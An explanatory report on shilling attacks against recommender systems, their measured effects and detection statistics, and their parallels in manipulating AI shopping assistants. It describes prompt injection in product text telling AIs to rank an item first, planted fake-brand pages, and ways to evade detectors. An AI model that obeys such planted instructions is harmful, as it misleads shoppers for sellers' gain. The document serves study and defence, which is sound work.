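# Shilling attacks on recommender systems as a model for the manipulation of AI shopping assistants

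## Recommender systems, AI shopping assistants and how each can be misled

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will like and shows them those items first. Online shops use these systems to suggest products, and streaming services to suggest films. Many of them rely on customers' ratings of things they have bought or watched. Almost anyone can open an account and leave a rating, so a seller can open accounts to leave false ratings. Computer scientists call this a shilling attack, or profile injection, and have measured its effects since the early 2000s.

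Shoppers now also take advice from assistants that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. These assistants read reviews, product listings and web pages and reply in ordinary sentences, and some can pay for purchases. Sellers have the same reason to mislead an assistant as a recommender system, but they must use different methods.

### Collaborative filtering and shilling

Most research on shilling concerns collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a person based on the ratings of people with similar tastes or on similarities between items' ratings. Lam and Riedl (2004) studied both variants, which they call user-user and item-item, in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*.

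The user-user variant predicts a customer's rating from the ratings of similar customers. Suppose Ana has given a kettle five stars and a toaster two, and the system has to predict her rating of a coffee grinder that she has never rated. It looks for customers whose ratings of the kettle and the toaster resemble hers, finds Ben and Chloe, and checks what they gave the grinder. If Ben gave it five stars and Chloe four, a plain average predicts 4.5 for Ana. Working systems give more weight to closer matches and less to people who have rated only a few of the same items. The item-item variant instead compares all the ratings of the grinder with all the ratings of the kettle, finds that customers who liked one tended to like the other, and predicts a high rating for Ana because she liked the kettle.

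Suppose a rival manufacturer opens an account and gives the kettle five stars, the toaster two and the grinder one. The new account looks like a third person with Ana's tastes, and the predicted rating drops from 4.5 to about 3.3. With three such accounts, it drops to 2.4. The kettle and the toaster are filler items, which a fake account rates only to look like a real user. The set of ratings that a fake account submits is its attack profile.

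The rival in this example has carried out a nuke attack, which is meant to get a product recommended less often. A push attack is meant to get a product, usually the attacker's own, recommended more often. Lam and Riedl also describe attacks that aim to make the recommendations worse in general until customers stop trusting the system, which may benefit a competing one.

Manipulation of this kind was already happening by 2004. Lam and Riedl recall that Sony Pictures admitted in June 2001 to promoting new films with quotes from invented critics, and that eBay users bought good feedback from one another to improve their reputations. They also cite an experiment in which people shifted their own ratings towards the system's predictions, even when those were inaccurate. If a shill succeeds in distorting the predictions, honest customers may therefore reinforce the distortion with their own later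 ratings.

Lam and Riedl also distinguish between recommender systems' predicting a score for a single item and producing an ordered list. If a shopper looks only at the first ten items, an attack that raises the score of the 500th item may change nothing that the shopper sees. An assistant often names just a few products, which makes a place in its answer more valuable and any position outside it less so.

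### What a shopping assistant does

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines a shopping assistant as a conversational system, built on a large language model, that helps users with online shopping tasks. In a typical exchange, a shopper asks for a quiet cordless vacuum cleaner for a small flat. The assistant may ask about budget or floor type. It then turns the request into searches and retrieves listings, reviews and articles. Software places the retrieved text alongside the shopper's request in the model's context, which is the text the model uses to compose its reply. The model then produces a comparison, a ranking or a single pick. If the assistant can make payments, it can also fill a basket and buy.

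According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT chooses products by considering price data and product descriptions from outside providers, other web content, and the answer the model would have given before any search. It may also display a summary of public website reviews, which OpenAI says it does not verify. The model also generates labels such as "Budget-friendly", which may mean only that reviewers often mention good value.

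Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, distinguish assistance, in which the AI system draws up a shortlist and the shopper chooses, from delegation, in which it selects the product and the shopper only approves the purchase. A misled assistant has more power under delegation because the shopper may never see the alternatives. Requiring approval offers little protection against this. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that when an agent pays through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service that OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, the user reviews the items and the total and then confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. This stops the agent from spending money without the user's knowledge, but it does not show whether a fake review influenced the choice.

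Some shopping assistants are run by the retailer and others by outside companies, and the two kinds have different information. Amazon runs Alexa for Shopping, which replaced its earlier assistant, Rufus, according to a May report by Axios (*Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026). Amazon says the assistant draws on a customer's past orders and conversations, compares prices and reviews, builds baskets, and can buy an item once it falls to a set price. Some customers have been able to use it by text message since November (James, 2026, *Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature*). Walmart's assistant, Sparky, gained image recognition and basket building that same month (Silberstein, 2026, *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays*).

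A retailer holds records of who ordered what, so in principle it can check who wrote a review and whether that person bought the product. Amazon says that Alexa for Shopping uses the shopper's own history, but its description of the assistant does not mention using reviewers' histories.

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse operate outside retailers' systems, so they can read public pages and any product data merchants choose to send them, but not retailers' account records. Partnerships can let them do more. For example, Walmart arranged in January for Gemini users to buy its goods inside the chat, Fortune (2026) reported. Retailers can also block these assistants, as Amazon did when it stopped Muse from buying on its site twelve days after Meta launched the assistant in September. Walmart, by contrast, announced in October that it would admit outside agents under a spending limit set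 by the customer, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026), which also reported Amazon's block. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026).

Sellers already have much to gain from manipulating AI shopping assistants. In a trade-group survey, about 49% of American consumers planned to use AI for their 2026 holiday purchases (Bennett, 2026, *Retail chief calls AI 'magic' as shoppers turn to chatbots*). *Straight to the Product* (2026) links people's conversations with assistants to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. On 44% of the days when someone visited a product page at a store the assistant had named, they viewed a product from the answer they had received. They viewed a product from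 a matched answer given to someone else on only 1.5% of those days. Because 89% of visits after a recommendation showed no link from the assistant, a retailer would have trouble noticing from its traffic that someone had tampered with the advice.

### The sources behind the advice

To mislead an outside assistant, a seller has to get text onto a page that the assistant reads. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) examined which pages assistants read. In a September 2026 audit, they took 117 product questions that real people had typed to chatbots and submitted each one three times to ChatGPT, to Gemini and to Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. They also sent the questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs, which software developers use, and collected 1,536 answers in total.

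The assistants rarely displayed the same sources. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini had on average 5.4% of their web domains in common, and in 76.7% of comparisons they had none. Answers from the same assistant also differed. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared about 18% of all the products they named between them, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true overlap in products is somewhat higher, because the count treats two spellings of one product as two products. A planted page could therefore influence one answer and be absent from the next, and anyone who tests an assistant with a single question may miss it.

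Editorial and product-review sites made up 56.7% of the domains that ChatGPT displayed and 45.2% of Gemini's, but a much smaller share of those in AI Overviews. About 56% of the domains in AI Overviews were forums and other user-written sites, retailers and marketplaces, or manufacturers' sites, where a seller can often write the text directly or pose as a customer. The shares are rough because a language model classified the sites and the researchers checked only a sample.

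Visible citations also understate how many pages could have influenced an answer. Through its API, ChatGPT's search returned about 37 pages per question, and the answer cited about three. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not tell whether the other 34 influenced the answer, so a shopper who opens every cited link could still miss a page that did.

In the same audit, ChatGPT's website and its API shared only 12.0% of their domains for identical questions sent moments apart, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. An experiment that successfully attacks a model through its API can therefore show that the model is vulnerable, but not how often ordinary shoppers would encounter the attack.

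### Six dimensions of an attack

Lam and Riedl proposed six dimensions for describing any shilling attack. They had fake accounts in mind, but only part of their discussion of cost depends on accounts, so the dimensions also apply to attacks on AI shopping assistants with little adjustment.

| Dimension | What it describes | Fake accounts in a recommender system | A seller's text in front of an assistant |
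|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Push, nuke, or damage to the whole system | Any of these | Any of these |
| Targets | The items and users that the attack aims at | A few products, sometimes only for users with certain tastes | A few products, for shoppers whose requests lead to the page |
| Required knowledge | What the attacker must find out first | Typical ratings, the algorithm and its settings | Which pages the assistant retrieves, which wording sways the model |
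| Cost | The effort and resources that the attack takes | Accounts, ratings, getting past tests that stop bots | Writing the text and getting it onto a page that the assistant retrieves |
| Algorithm dependence | Whether the attack works on one algorithm or many | User-user, item-item or both | One model and search engine, or several |
| Detectability | How easily operators and users notice | Odd patterns across accounts | Odd wording on a page |

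Some of these trade off against each other. Lam and Riedl expected an attack on one specific algorithm to need fewer resources for the same effect, but more knowledge of how that algorithm works. Sellers who write for assistants face a similar choice. ChatGPT and Gemini share few sources, which suggests that a page placed to reach one will often fail to reach the other. Lam and Riedl also predicted an arms race over detection, like the one over spam email, in which attackers would respond to each new detector with a new disguise.

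### One text instead of many accounts

Sellers who write for AI assistants use two main techniques. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or planning web content so that AI assistants mention or recommend a product. Much of it is ordinary marketing, and Guo and colleagues note that retailers already modify their websites for this purpose. It becomes deceptive when the content is false or hides who wrote it. Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a seller could add a line to a product description instructing any AI system to rank that product first. This can work because the model receives the shopper's request and the retrieved pages together as text, and may fail to distinguish the shopper's wishes from instructions in the pages. The two techniques require different remedies, because a filter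 that removes instructions will not stop a fake review that contains none.

Both push and nuke attacks have counterparts in attacks on AI assistants. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers influence AI shoppers, cites earlier work in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors' products. A Chinese television report showed in 2026 that assistants had also recommended fake brands.

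A classic shill changes stored ratings. The recommender system combines these with everyone else's, so one false account usually has little effect and the attacker needs many. The attacker may also have to wait for the false ratings to take effect. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that some recommender systems, including collaborative filtering, cannot take in new users or items until somebody updates the model. For this reason, most of the research deals with attacks on the data from which a system learns. A shopping assistant, by contrast, takes in a seller's text when it answers, without waiting for an update, and no fixed rule makes it count each author only once.

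One text may then be enough to mislead an assistant. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) bases its test on that assumption. It replaces one sentence in each of 1,000 ordinary articles with a version that names an invented brand, then checks whether the brand appears in the assistants' answers. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), a study of fake brands in retrieved web pages, states the claim in its title. Older research describes a similar attack. Zhang and colleagues list altering an item's information separately from injecting fake users, and a doctored product description fits that category better than it fits shilling.

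The contrast has limits, because a single text has to be among the pages that the assistant retrieves, where it competes with dozens of others. When an assistant summarises hundreds of reviews of one product, a lone fake review may have little effect, and the seller again needs many reviews and probably many accounts. Manipulation of assistants ranges from cases that closely resemble shilling to cases that hardly resemble it.

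Two questions remain. The first is what the older findings predict about sellers dealing with AI assistants. Lam and Riedl, for example, suspected that products with few ratings would be the easiest to manipulate. The corresponding guess today is that an assistant is easiest to mislead about products that have little written about them online. The second question is which of the older defences would also work for assistants. Many of those defences compare accounts with one another. Amazon has the accounts behind the reviews on its own site, but an outside assistant that retrieves a page of reviews often has little more than the text and a name.

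## The 2004 MovieLens experiments: push and nuke attacks measured

In the early 2000s, Michael O'Mahony and colleagues carried out some of the first systematic attacks on collaborative filtering, using fake accounts that could both push and nuke items. They built a formal framework for the weaknesses of user-user systems and tested it in experiments, according to *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005). In 2004, Lam and Riedl extended this work by testing whether item-item systems are equally vulnerable, and whether changing a prediction also changes the list of recommendations a customer sees.

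### How one fake account changes a prediction

*Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, 2006) illustrates a push attack with an invented book site. Alice has rated four books, and the site must predict her rating of a fifth, Item6. Eve, who wrote Item6, wants the site to recommend it. The site finds the account whose ratings correlate most closely with Alice's and uses that account's rating of Item6 as its prediction. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and −1 means that they move in opposite directions.

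| Account | Correlation with Alice | Rating of Item6 |
|---|---|---|
| User6 | 0.94 | 2 |
| User2 | 0.76 | 2 |
| User3 | 0.72 | 1 |
| User4 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Attack1 (fake) | 1.00 | 5 |
| Attack3 (fake) | 0.93 | 5 |
| Attack2 (fake) | 0.89 | 5 |

The other three genuine users have a correlation of −1.00 with Alice, so they don't affect the prediction. Before the attack, Alice's nearest neighbour is User6, and the site predicts a 2. After Eve adds her accounts, the nearest neighbour is Attack1, and the prediction rises to 5. In a companion example, a nuke attack lowers the prediction from a neutral 3 to a 1 in the same way.

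Attack1's perfect correlation with Alice is based on only two books that both have rated. Two pairs of ratings always give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, unless one person rated both books the same. The usual correction for having few shared items would move Attack1 well down the table. Attack3, which shares four books with Alice, would then come first, and the site would still predict a 5.

Working systems also combine the ratings of several neighbours. Lam and Riedl used up to 20 and this formula:

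$$p_{u,i} = \bar{r}_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar{r}_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here p is the predicted rating of item i for customer u, and r̄ᵤ is the average of all the customer's ratings. Each v is a neighbour who has rated the item, and w is the correlation between that neighbour and the customer. The system calculates how far each neighbour's rating of the item is above or below that neighbour's own average. It then averages these differences, giving more weight to neighbours with higher correlations, and adds the result to the customer's average.

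With Alice's three nearest neighbours and no correction for shared items, the formula predicts about 2.5 for Item6 before the attack and about 3.9 after it. After the attack, User6 is still one of the three neighbours, but the other two are fake.

An item-item system is harder to manipulate because it relies on Alice's own ratings of similar books, which Eve cannot change. Eve can only try to change which books count as similar to Item6, and her accounts supply only some of the ratings used in that comparison.

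### Setting up the experiments

Lam and Riedl belonged to GroupLens, the research group at the University of Minnesota that runs the film recommendation site MovieLens. They added fake accounts to a dataset of 999,799 real ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, that 7,463 users had given to 3,404 films. They chose 22 target films with between zero and 2,654 ratings each, including obscure films, new releases and long-standing favourites.

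The experiments used two kinds of fake account. A RandomBot draws its ratings of all non-target films from a bell curve centered on 3.6, the average of all ratings on the site. An AverageBot draws its rating of each non-target film from a bell curve centered on that film's own average, so it looks more like a typical user. The attacker needs to know more to build an AverageBot, but MovieLens displayed film averages, as did the Internet Movie Database. Both bots give the target films a 5 in a push attack and a 1 in a nuke attack.

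Each bot rated every film on the site. Earlier attacks had used shorter profiles, which worked poorly against systems that shrink correlations between users who have rated few of the same items. A hundred such bots add only 1.3% to the number of users but about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as all the real users had given.

The researchers ran 24 experiments, varying the algorithm, the type of bot, the aim (push or nuke) and the number of fake accounts (25, 50 or 100). They judged the results mainly by two measures. Prediction shift is the average change an attack causes in a target item's predicted rating. Top-N occupancy is the expected number of target items in the first N places of a user's recommendation list.

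The second measure, occupancy, divides tied places equally among the tied films. Suppose a list has five places, one target film is in second place, and another is tied with two ordinary films for the last two places. The first target counts as 1 and the second as two thirds, so the occupancy is about 1.67. Lam and Riedl set N at 40 because half of the searches for recommendations on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films.

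### What 100 fake accounts achieved

The table gives the results for the largest attacks. A positive prediction shift means that the rating moved in the direction the attacker wanted.

| Algorithm | Aim | Fake accounts | Prediction shift | Change in top-40 occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-user | Push | RandomBot | 0.83 | +1,649% |
| User-user | Push | AverageBot | 1.30 | +1,918% |
| User-user | Nuke | RandomBot | 0.76 | −32% |
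| User-user | Nuke | AverageBot | 0.96 | −75% |
| Item-item | Push | RandomBot | 0.07 | +229% |
| Item-item | Push | AverageBot | 0.47 | +117% |
| Item-item | Nuke | RandomBot | −0.09 | +333% |
| Item-item | Nuke | AverageBot | 0.36 | −71% |

On the user-user system, 100 AverageBots raised the targets' predicted ratings by 1.30 points. Before the attack, a user's top 40 contained an average of 0.57 of the 22 target films. The attack increased that by 1,918%, to about 11.5, so a target's average chance of appearing in a given user's list rose from roughly 3% to roughly 52%.

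Most of this effect came from the first 25 AverageBots, which produced a prediction shift of 1.03. Quadrupling their number increased the shift by only about a quarter. Lam and Riedl also tested whether the system was vulnerable because it used only 20 neighbours, so that a few fakes could crowd out the honest ones. When they repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours, the system was slightly easier to attack.

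The item-item system was much less affected. The same 100 AverageBots shifted its predictions by 0.47 points, about as much as 25 RandomBots shifted those of the user-user system. Its percentage changes in occupancy look large because the average list started with only 0.24 target films. Even after the most successful push attack, an average top 40 contained fewer than one of the 22 targets. Lam and Riedl therefore advised operators to prefer item-item systems. This advice applies less clearly to nuke attacks, in which AverageBots removed 71% of the targets' places on the item-item system and 75% on the user-user system.

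One attack backfired. When 100 RandomBots tried to nuke the targets on the item-item system, the predicted ratings rose slightly and the targets appeared more than four times as often as before. Lam and Riedl could not explain this, but they found in small worked cases that the same attack could move an item in one direction for some users and in the opposite direction for others. An attacker who misjudges the algorithm may therefore promote a competitor.

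Prediction shift and occupancy sometimes rank attacks differently. In a push attack on the item-item system, AverageBots shifted the average prediction several times as far as RandomBots, which barely moved it, but RandomBots raised occupancy more. A film moves up a list only if it overtakes the films above it, and an average over all users does not show how often that happens. Occupancy is therefore the better measure of an attack's value to a seller when the system produces lists.

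Operators would have had trouble noticing the attacks from their usual measure of quality, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. No attack raised it by more than 0.023 points. Users would hardly have noticed such a change, especially because MovieLens displayed predictions in half-point steps. But some of the increases were as large as the differences researchers treat as significant when comparing algorithms, so Lam and Riedl did not rule out that an alert operator could catch some attacks this way. Later detectors examined individual accounts instead of overall accuracy.

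### Which films were easiest to push

Lam and Riedl had expected three properties of a film to affect how easily an attacker could promote or demote it: the number of its ratings, their average, and their spread. They measured spread by entropy, which is high when viewers' ratings are scattered across the scale. For each property, they then calculated r², the share of the variation in an attack's effect that a straight-line relationship with the property accounts for.

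A film's number of ratings mattered most. When 100 AverageBots pushed the targets on the user-user system, this number accounted for 87% of the variation in how much the targets' occupancy rose (r² = 0.874), and films with few ratings gained the most. The formula helps to explain why, since the system can draw only on neighbours who have rated the film. If eight real people have rated it, fake accounts can fill most of the 20 places even if they resemble the customer only loosely. To fill those places when 2,000 real people have rated it, the fakes must resemble the customer more closely than nearly all of those people do.

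This relationship comes from only 22 films, and it did not hold on the item-item system or for prediction shift. A film's average rating was related to prediction shift on both systems but not to occupancy on either. The entropy of a film's ratings, which is higher when viewers disagree about the film, was unrelated to either measure on either system. In one typical comparison, its r² was 0.004.

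The result about obscure items is the most worrying for a shop, because every new product starts with no ratings and its maker has the most to gain from early sales. Lam and Riedl suggested giving new items a starting set of ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers. In his later experiments, Williams also found sparsely rated films the most vulnerable, although popular ones were not safe.

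### Attacks that need less knowledge

An AverageBot attack seems to require knowing the average rating of every item on a site. Researchers at DePaul University in Chicago, including Robin Burke, Bamshad Mobasher and Chad Williams, looked for attacks that would work with less information. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005) distinguish an attack's knowledge cost, the effort of learning about the system and its users, from its execution cost, the effort of entering the accounts and ratings.

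The DePaul group described every attack profile as a target item, randomly chosen filler items and, in some attacks, a few selected items that the attacker picks for a purpose. The models differ in which items the attacker selects and how the attacker rates them. The table combines the DePaul models with the reverse bandwagon attack as listed by Yang (2015) in *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*.

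| Attack model | Selected items | Ratings of filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (RandomBot) | None | Around the average of all ratings | That one average |
| Average (AverageBot) | None | Around each item's own average | The average of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Best-sellers, with the top rating | Around the average of all ratings | Which items are popular |
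| Segment | Items that a certain group likes, with the top rating | The lowest rating | What that group likes |
| Reverse bandwagon | Unpopular items, with an extreme rating | Around the average of all ratings | Which items are unpopular |
| Love/hate | None | The top rating, when the aim is to nuke | Nothing |

The bandwagon attack exploits the few best-sellers that attract a large share of all ratings. A fake account that praises them has something in common with almost every customer, and anyone can find out which items they are. Williams tested the attack on a smaller set of MovieLens data, with 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, and pushed 50 target films one at a time. His fake accounts gave top marks to the five most-rated films, which included *Star Wars* and *Titanic*. The attack did nearly as well as the average attack, which requires figures from the site itself.

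The average attack also needed less information than it had seemed to. In Williams's tests, it worked best when each fake account rated only around 50 films, about 3% of the total, so an attacker would need only those films' average ratings. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, likewise found that attacks could succeed when the attacker knew very little about the ratings. Keeping average ratings secret would therefore offer a shop little protection.

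Williams's results contradict researchers' assumption that a nuke attack is simply a push attack in reverse. In a push attack with fake accounts equal to 5% of the users, the average attack shifted predictions by 1.7 points and the random attack by a little over 1.4. In nuke attacks, the random attack did better than the average attack, and the love/hate attack, which requires no knowledge, did better than both.

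The prediction formula may explain this. A love/hate account gives the top rating to everything except its target, so its average is close to 5 and its single rating of 1 counts as a drop of almost four points. For an account whose ratings centre on 3.6, a rating of 1 counts as a drop of only about 2.6 points, and a rating of 5 in a push attack counts as a rise of only about 1.4.

### The segment attack on item-item systems

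None of the early models did much damage to item-item systems, so shops seemed able to protect themselves by choosing the right algorithm, until Burke and colleagues saw a way round this. An item-item system would recommend Eve's book to Alice if the book's ratings resembled those of books Alice already likes. Eve would create accounts that rate her own book and Alice's favourites alike, and rate other books differently. She would have to know Alice's favourites and mount a separate attack for every customer.

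Mobasher and colleagues made the idea practical by aiming at a group of customers instead of one person. An author of children's fantasy does not know what each reader likes, but can safely guess that many fantasy readers like Harry Potter. In the segment attack, fake accounts give the top rating to the target and a few items known to be popular with the group, and the lowest rating to their filler items. An item-item system then treats the target as similar to the group's favourites and unlike everything else.

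*Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2006) tested the attack with five horror films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The attack targeted users who had rated at least three of them 4 or 5. In the smaller MovieLens dataset, fake accounts equal to 1% of the users, or about ten accounts, shifted the item-item system's predictions for this group by 0.6 points. The effect across all users was unremarkable, so an operator who checked only the overall average would miss most of the effect on horror fans.

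The attack also worked on users who liked Harrison Ford films, and its effect was stronger when the target group was defined more narrowly. Users who liked three of the five horror films were affected more than those who liked only one, though liking two was enough for a strong effect. Item-item systems still gave some protection, since the same attack moved predictions further in user-user systems.

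A seller might want to push its own product and nuke its rivals at the same time. Burke and colleagues found that this is hard to do in a user-user system because horror fans, for example, like the competing horror films too. An account that rates those films low no longer resembles a horror fan, so the system will not count it as a neighbour. Burke and colleagues also described a probing attack, in which someone runs small trial attacks to learn which algorithm a site uses before attempting a large one.

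The DePaul group later gave more cautious advice than Lam and Riedl. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) concludes that both variants are highly vulnerable to particular attacks, and that hybrid systems, which combine different sources of information, may be more robust.

### Attacks on systems that learn

Many later recommender systems use machine learning. One common method, matrix factorisation, learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item and combines the two lists to predict a rating; other systems use neural networks. Fake profiles written by simple rules tend to look alike and can form visible clusters, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) notes, so researchers began to use optimisation to find the fake ratings that would put the target in front of the most users once the system had learned from them. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020)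 attacked matrix factorisation this way in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, and Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) attacked neural networks in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*. With fake accounts equal to 5% of the users, Huang and colleagues got unpopular items recommended to about 52.6 times as many people on data from the music site Last.fm. The absolute gain can be small, however. On a MovieLens set of about a million ratings, randomly chosen targets reached only about 1% of users, roughly 1.2 times as many as with the best earlier attack. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, report that fake accounts run by language-model agents now promote items better than earlier methods and make common detectors less effective.

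### Simulated attacks and real ones

All of these attacks were simulated. The researchers added fake accounts to a copy of the real MovieLens ratings and recalculated the predictions. No operator was watching for the fake accounts, and no customer saw the altered lists or bought anything from them. The experiments measured how far fake accounts could shift an algorithm's predictions, which is only one part of what determines a seller's gain.

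Lam and Riedl also looked for real shilling on MovieLens, their own site. They did the study partly because a long-standing user was convinced that people were shilling new films. They searched hard for suspicious rating patterns but found no evidence of this. Their result is weak evidence about shops, because MovieLens sold nothing and a film studio had little to gain there. Studies of fake reviews on Amazon provide evidence of what sellers do when money is at stake.

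Lam and Riedl's bots were also unrealistically conspicuous. They made no attempt to hide the bots or keep costs down, and they acknowledged that an operator could easily spot accounts that had rated thousands of films. The DePaul attacks used much shorter profiles, but on a site with only 943 users. Ten fake accounts are about 1% of such a site, whereas an attacker would need 100,000 for the same share of a shop with ten million customers who leave ratings. The experiments do not establish whether an attacker would need that many, since a product with few ratings may take far fewer.

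### Predictions for shopping assistants

If the same patterns hold for AI shopping assistants, sellers will find it easiest to push products that little has been written about, especially new ones. They will need only public facts about popular products and typical buyers, not inside knowledge of the assistant. A manipulation that works on one model will often have little effect on another, and some attempts to bury a competitor's product will promote it instead. Text aimed at one kind of shopper will change the advice those shoppers get but barely affect the assistant's average performance.

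## The DePaul detectors: statistics that separate fake raters from real ones

In 2005, Paul-Alexandru Chirita, Wolfgang Nejdl and Cristian Zamfir proposed several statistics for finding fake accounts, which a system's overall accuracy rarely reveals. The DePaul group added more statistics and trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to combine them and identify each account as real or fake. Calculating these statistics requires a whole site's rating records, which an outside shopping assistant usually doesn't have.

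The DePaul group believed an effective attack has to leave a pattern. Williams argues that the known attacks work well because researchers designed them by working backwards from the recommendation algorithm. An attacker who departs from them to avoid detection should therefore have less effect per account and need more accounts, which makes the attack easier to notice by other means.

### Strong opinions about obscure items

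Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) measures how far an account's ratings are from each item's average. It gives the most weight to items that few people have rated:

$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar{r}_i|}{NR_i}$$

Here Nᵤ is the number of items account u has rated, r is the account's rating of item i, r̄ᵢ is the item's average rating, and NRᵢ is the item's number of ratings. The weighting makes sense because items with few ratings are the easiest to push, and a fake 5 is often far from their average.

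Suppose a fake account rates three films, deviating by 3 points on a film with 5 ratings and by 1 point on each of two films with 1,000 ratings. Its RDMA is (3/5 + 1/1,000 + 1/1,000) / 3, or about 0.20. An honest user who deviates by 1 point on films with 1,000, 500 and 50 ratings gets (1/1,000 + 1/500 + 1/50) / 3, or about 0.008. The fake account's score is about 26 times as high, almost entirely because of the film with 5 ratings.

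An attacker can lower this score by padding the profile. If the fake account rates another 97 popular films and deviates by 1 point on each, its RDMA drops to about 0.007, slightly below the honest user's. A variant called weighted degree of agreement (WDA) doesn't divide by the number of rated items, so padding doesn't lower the score. The padded account's WDA is about 0.70 and the honest user's is 0.023. However, honest people who rate many obscure films also get high WDA scores.

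Another variant, weighted deviation from mean agreement (WDMA), keeps that division but squares the number of ratings each item has. In the three-film example, the fake account's WDMA is about 0.04 and the honest user's is about 0.00014, so the ratio between them grows from 26 to nearly 300.

All three versions need only the account's ratings and each item's average and number of ratings. They can go wrong in two ways. An honest fan who gives an obscure film a 5 when everyone else gave it a 2 looks just like the shill, and a large attack changes the averages used for comparison. If five honest viewers gave a film an average of 2 and 45 fake accounts then give it a 5, the average rises to 4.7. Each fake account now deviates by only 0.3 on a film with 50 ratings. With the same two popular films in its profile, a fake account has an RDMA of about 0.003, well below the honest user's.

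### Similar neighbours and long profiles

Degree of similarity with top neighbours (DegSim) is the average correlation between an account and the k accounts most similar to it:

$$\mathrm{DegSim}_u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in \text{top } k} w_{u,v}$$

Fake accounts built the same way look alike, so a high DegSim is suspicious. To calculate it, the operator has to find each account's nearest neighbours by comparing every pair of accounts. The smaller MovieLens dataset, with 943 users, has about 444,000 pairs. A shop with ten million customers who leave ratings would have about 50 trillion.

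Williams used two versions of DegSim because neither worked for all profile lengths. One averages similarity over 450 neighbours, about half of all accounts, and is most useful for very short or very long profiles. Long profiles from a random attack stand out because their ratings don't depend on which films people like, so they have unusually little in common with most users. The other version works better for profiles of medium length. It uses only the two nearest neighbours and gives less weight to similarities based on few shared films.

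Profile length itself is the simplest clue, because few people rate thousands of items by hand. The DePaul group's measure is

$$\mathrm{LengthVar}_u = \frac{|n_u-\bar{n}|}{\sum_{v}(n_v-\bar{n})^2}$$

where nᵤ is the number of ratings from account u and n̄ is the average across all accounts. The denominator is the same for everyone, so the measure simply ranks accounts by their distance from the average. In Williams's data, the average user had rated 106 films. A fake account that rates all 1,682 films is 1,576 away from that average. One that rates 50 is only 56 away, which is closer than a real user with the minimum of 20 ratings.

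### Features fitted to particular attacks

These general statistics couldn't reliably distinguish short fake profiles from honest users with unusual tastes, so the DePaul group added features based on how each attack model builds its profiles.

For the average attack, the program takes each item to which an account gave the top rating and supposes that it is the target. It then calculates how far the account's other ratings are from the items' averages and keeps the lowest result:

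$$\mathrm{MeanVar}_u = \min_{t}\ \frac{1}{|P_u|-1}\sum_{i \neq t}(r_{u,i}-\bar{r}_i)^2$$

Here Pᵤ is the set of items the account has rated and t is the supposed target. A very low value is suspicious because real people usually disagree with the majority about something. For the random attack, a similar procedure instead looks for an unusually low correlation between an account's ratings and the items' averages. Both features require every item's average rating.

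Filler mean target difference (FMTD) is used to detect attacks that rely on extreme ratings. It is the gap between the average of an account's top ratings and the average of all its other ratings, adjusted for the typical gap on the site. A segment-attack account gives only 5s and 1s, so its gap before adjustment is 4. An honest user whose top ratings are 5s and whose other ratings average 3.3 has a gap of 1.7. To detect nuke attacks, the program uses the account's lowest ratings instead of its top ones.

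Target model focus (TMF) compares accounts with one another. The other features have already picked out a suspected target in each profile, and TMF measures how often the same suspected target appears across the site. All the accounts in an attack have the same target, while an honest user's suspected target is usually a favourite film, which varies from person to person.

Williams compared the features by information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about whether an account is fake. With fake accounts equal to 5% of the real users, a perfect feature would score 0.276 bits. The table gives averages over profiles covering 3% to 100% of all films.

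| Feature | Random push | Average push | Segment push | Love/hate nuke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile length | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.267 |
| WDMA | 0.248 | 0.238 | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| RDMA | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.239 | 0.249 |
| DegSim, 450 neighbours | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| DegSim, 2 neighbours | 0.103 | 0.177 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
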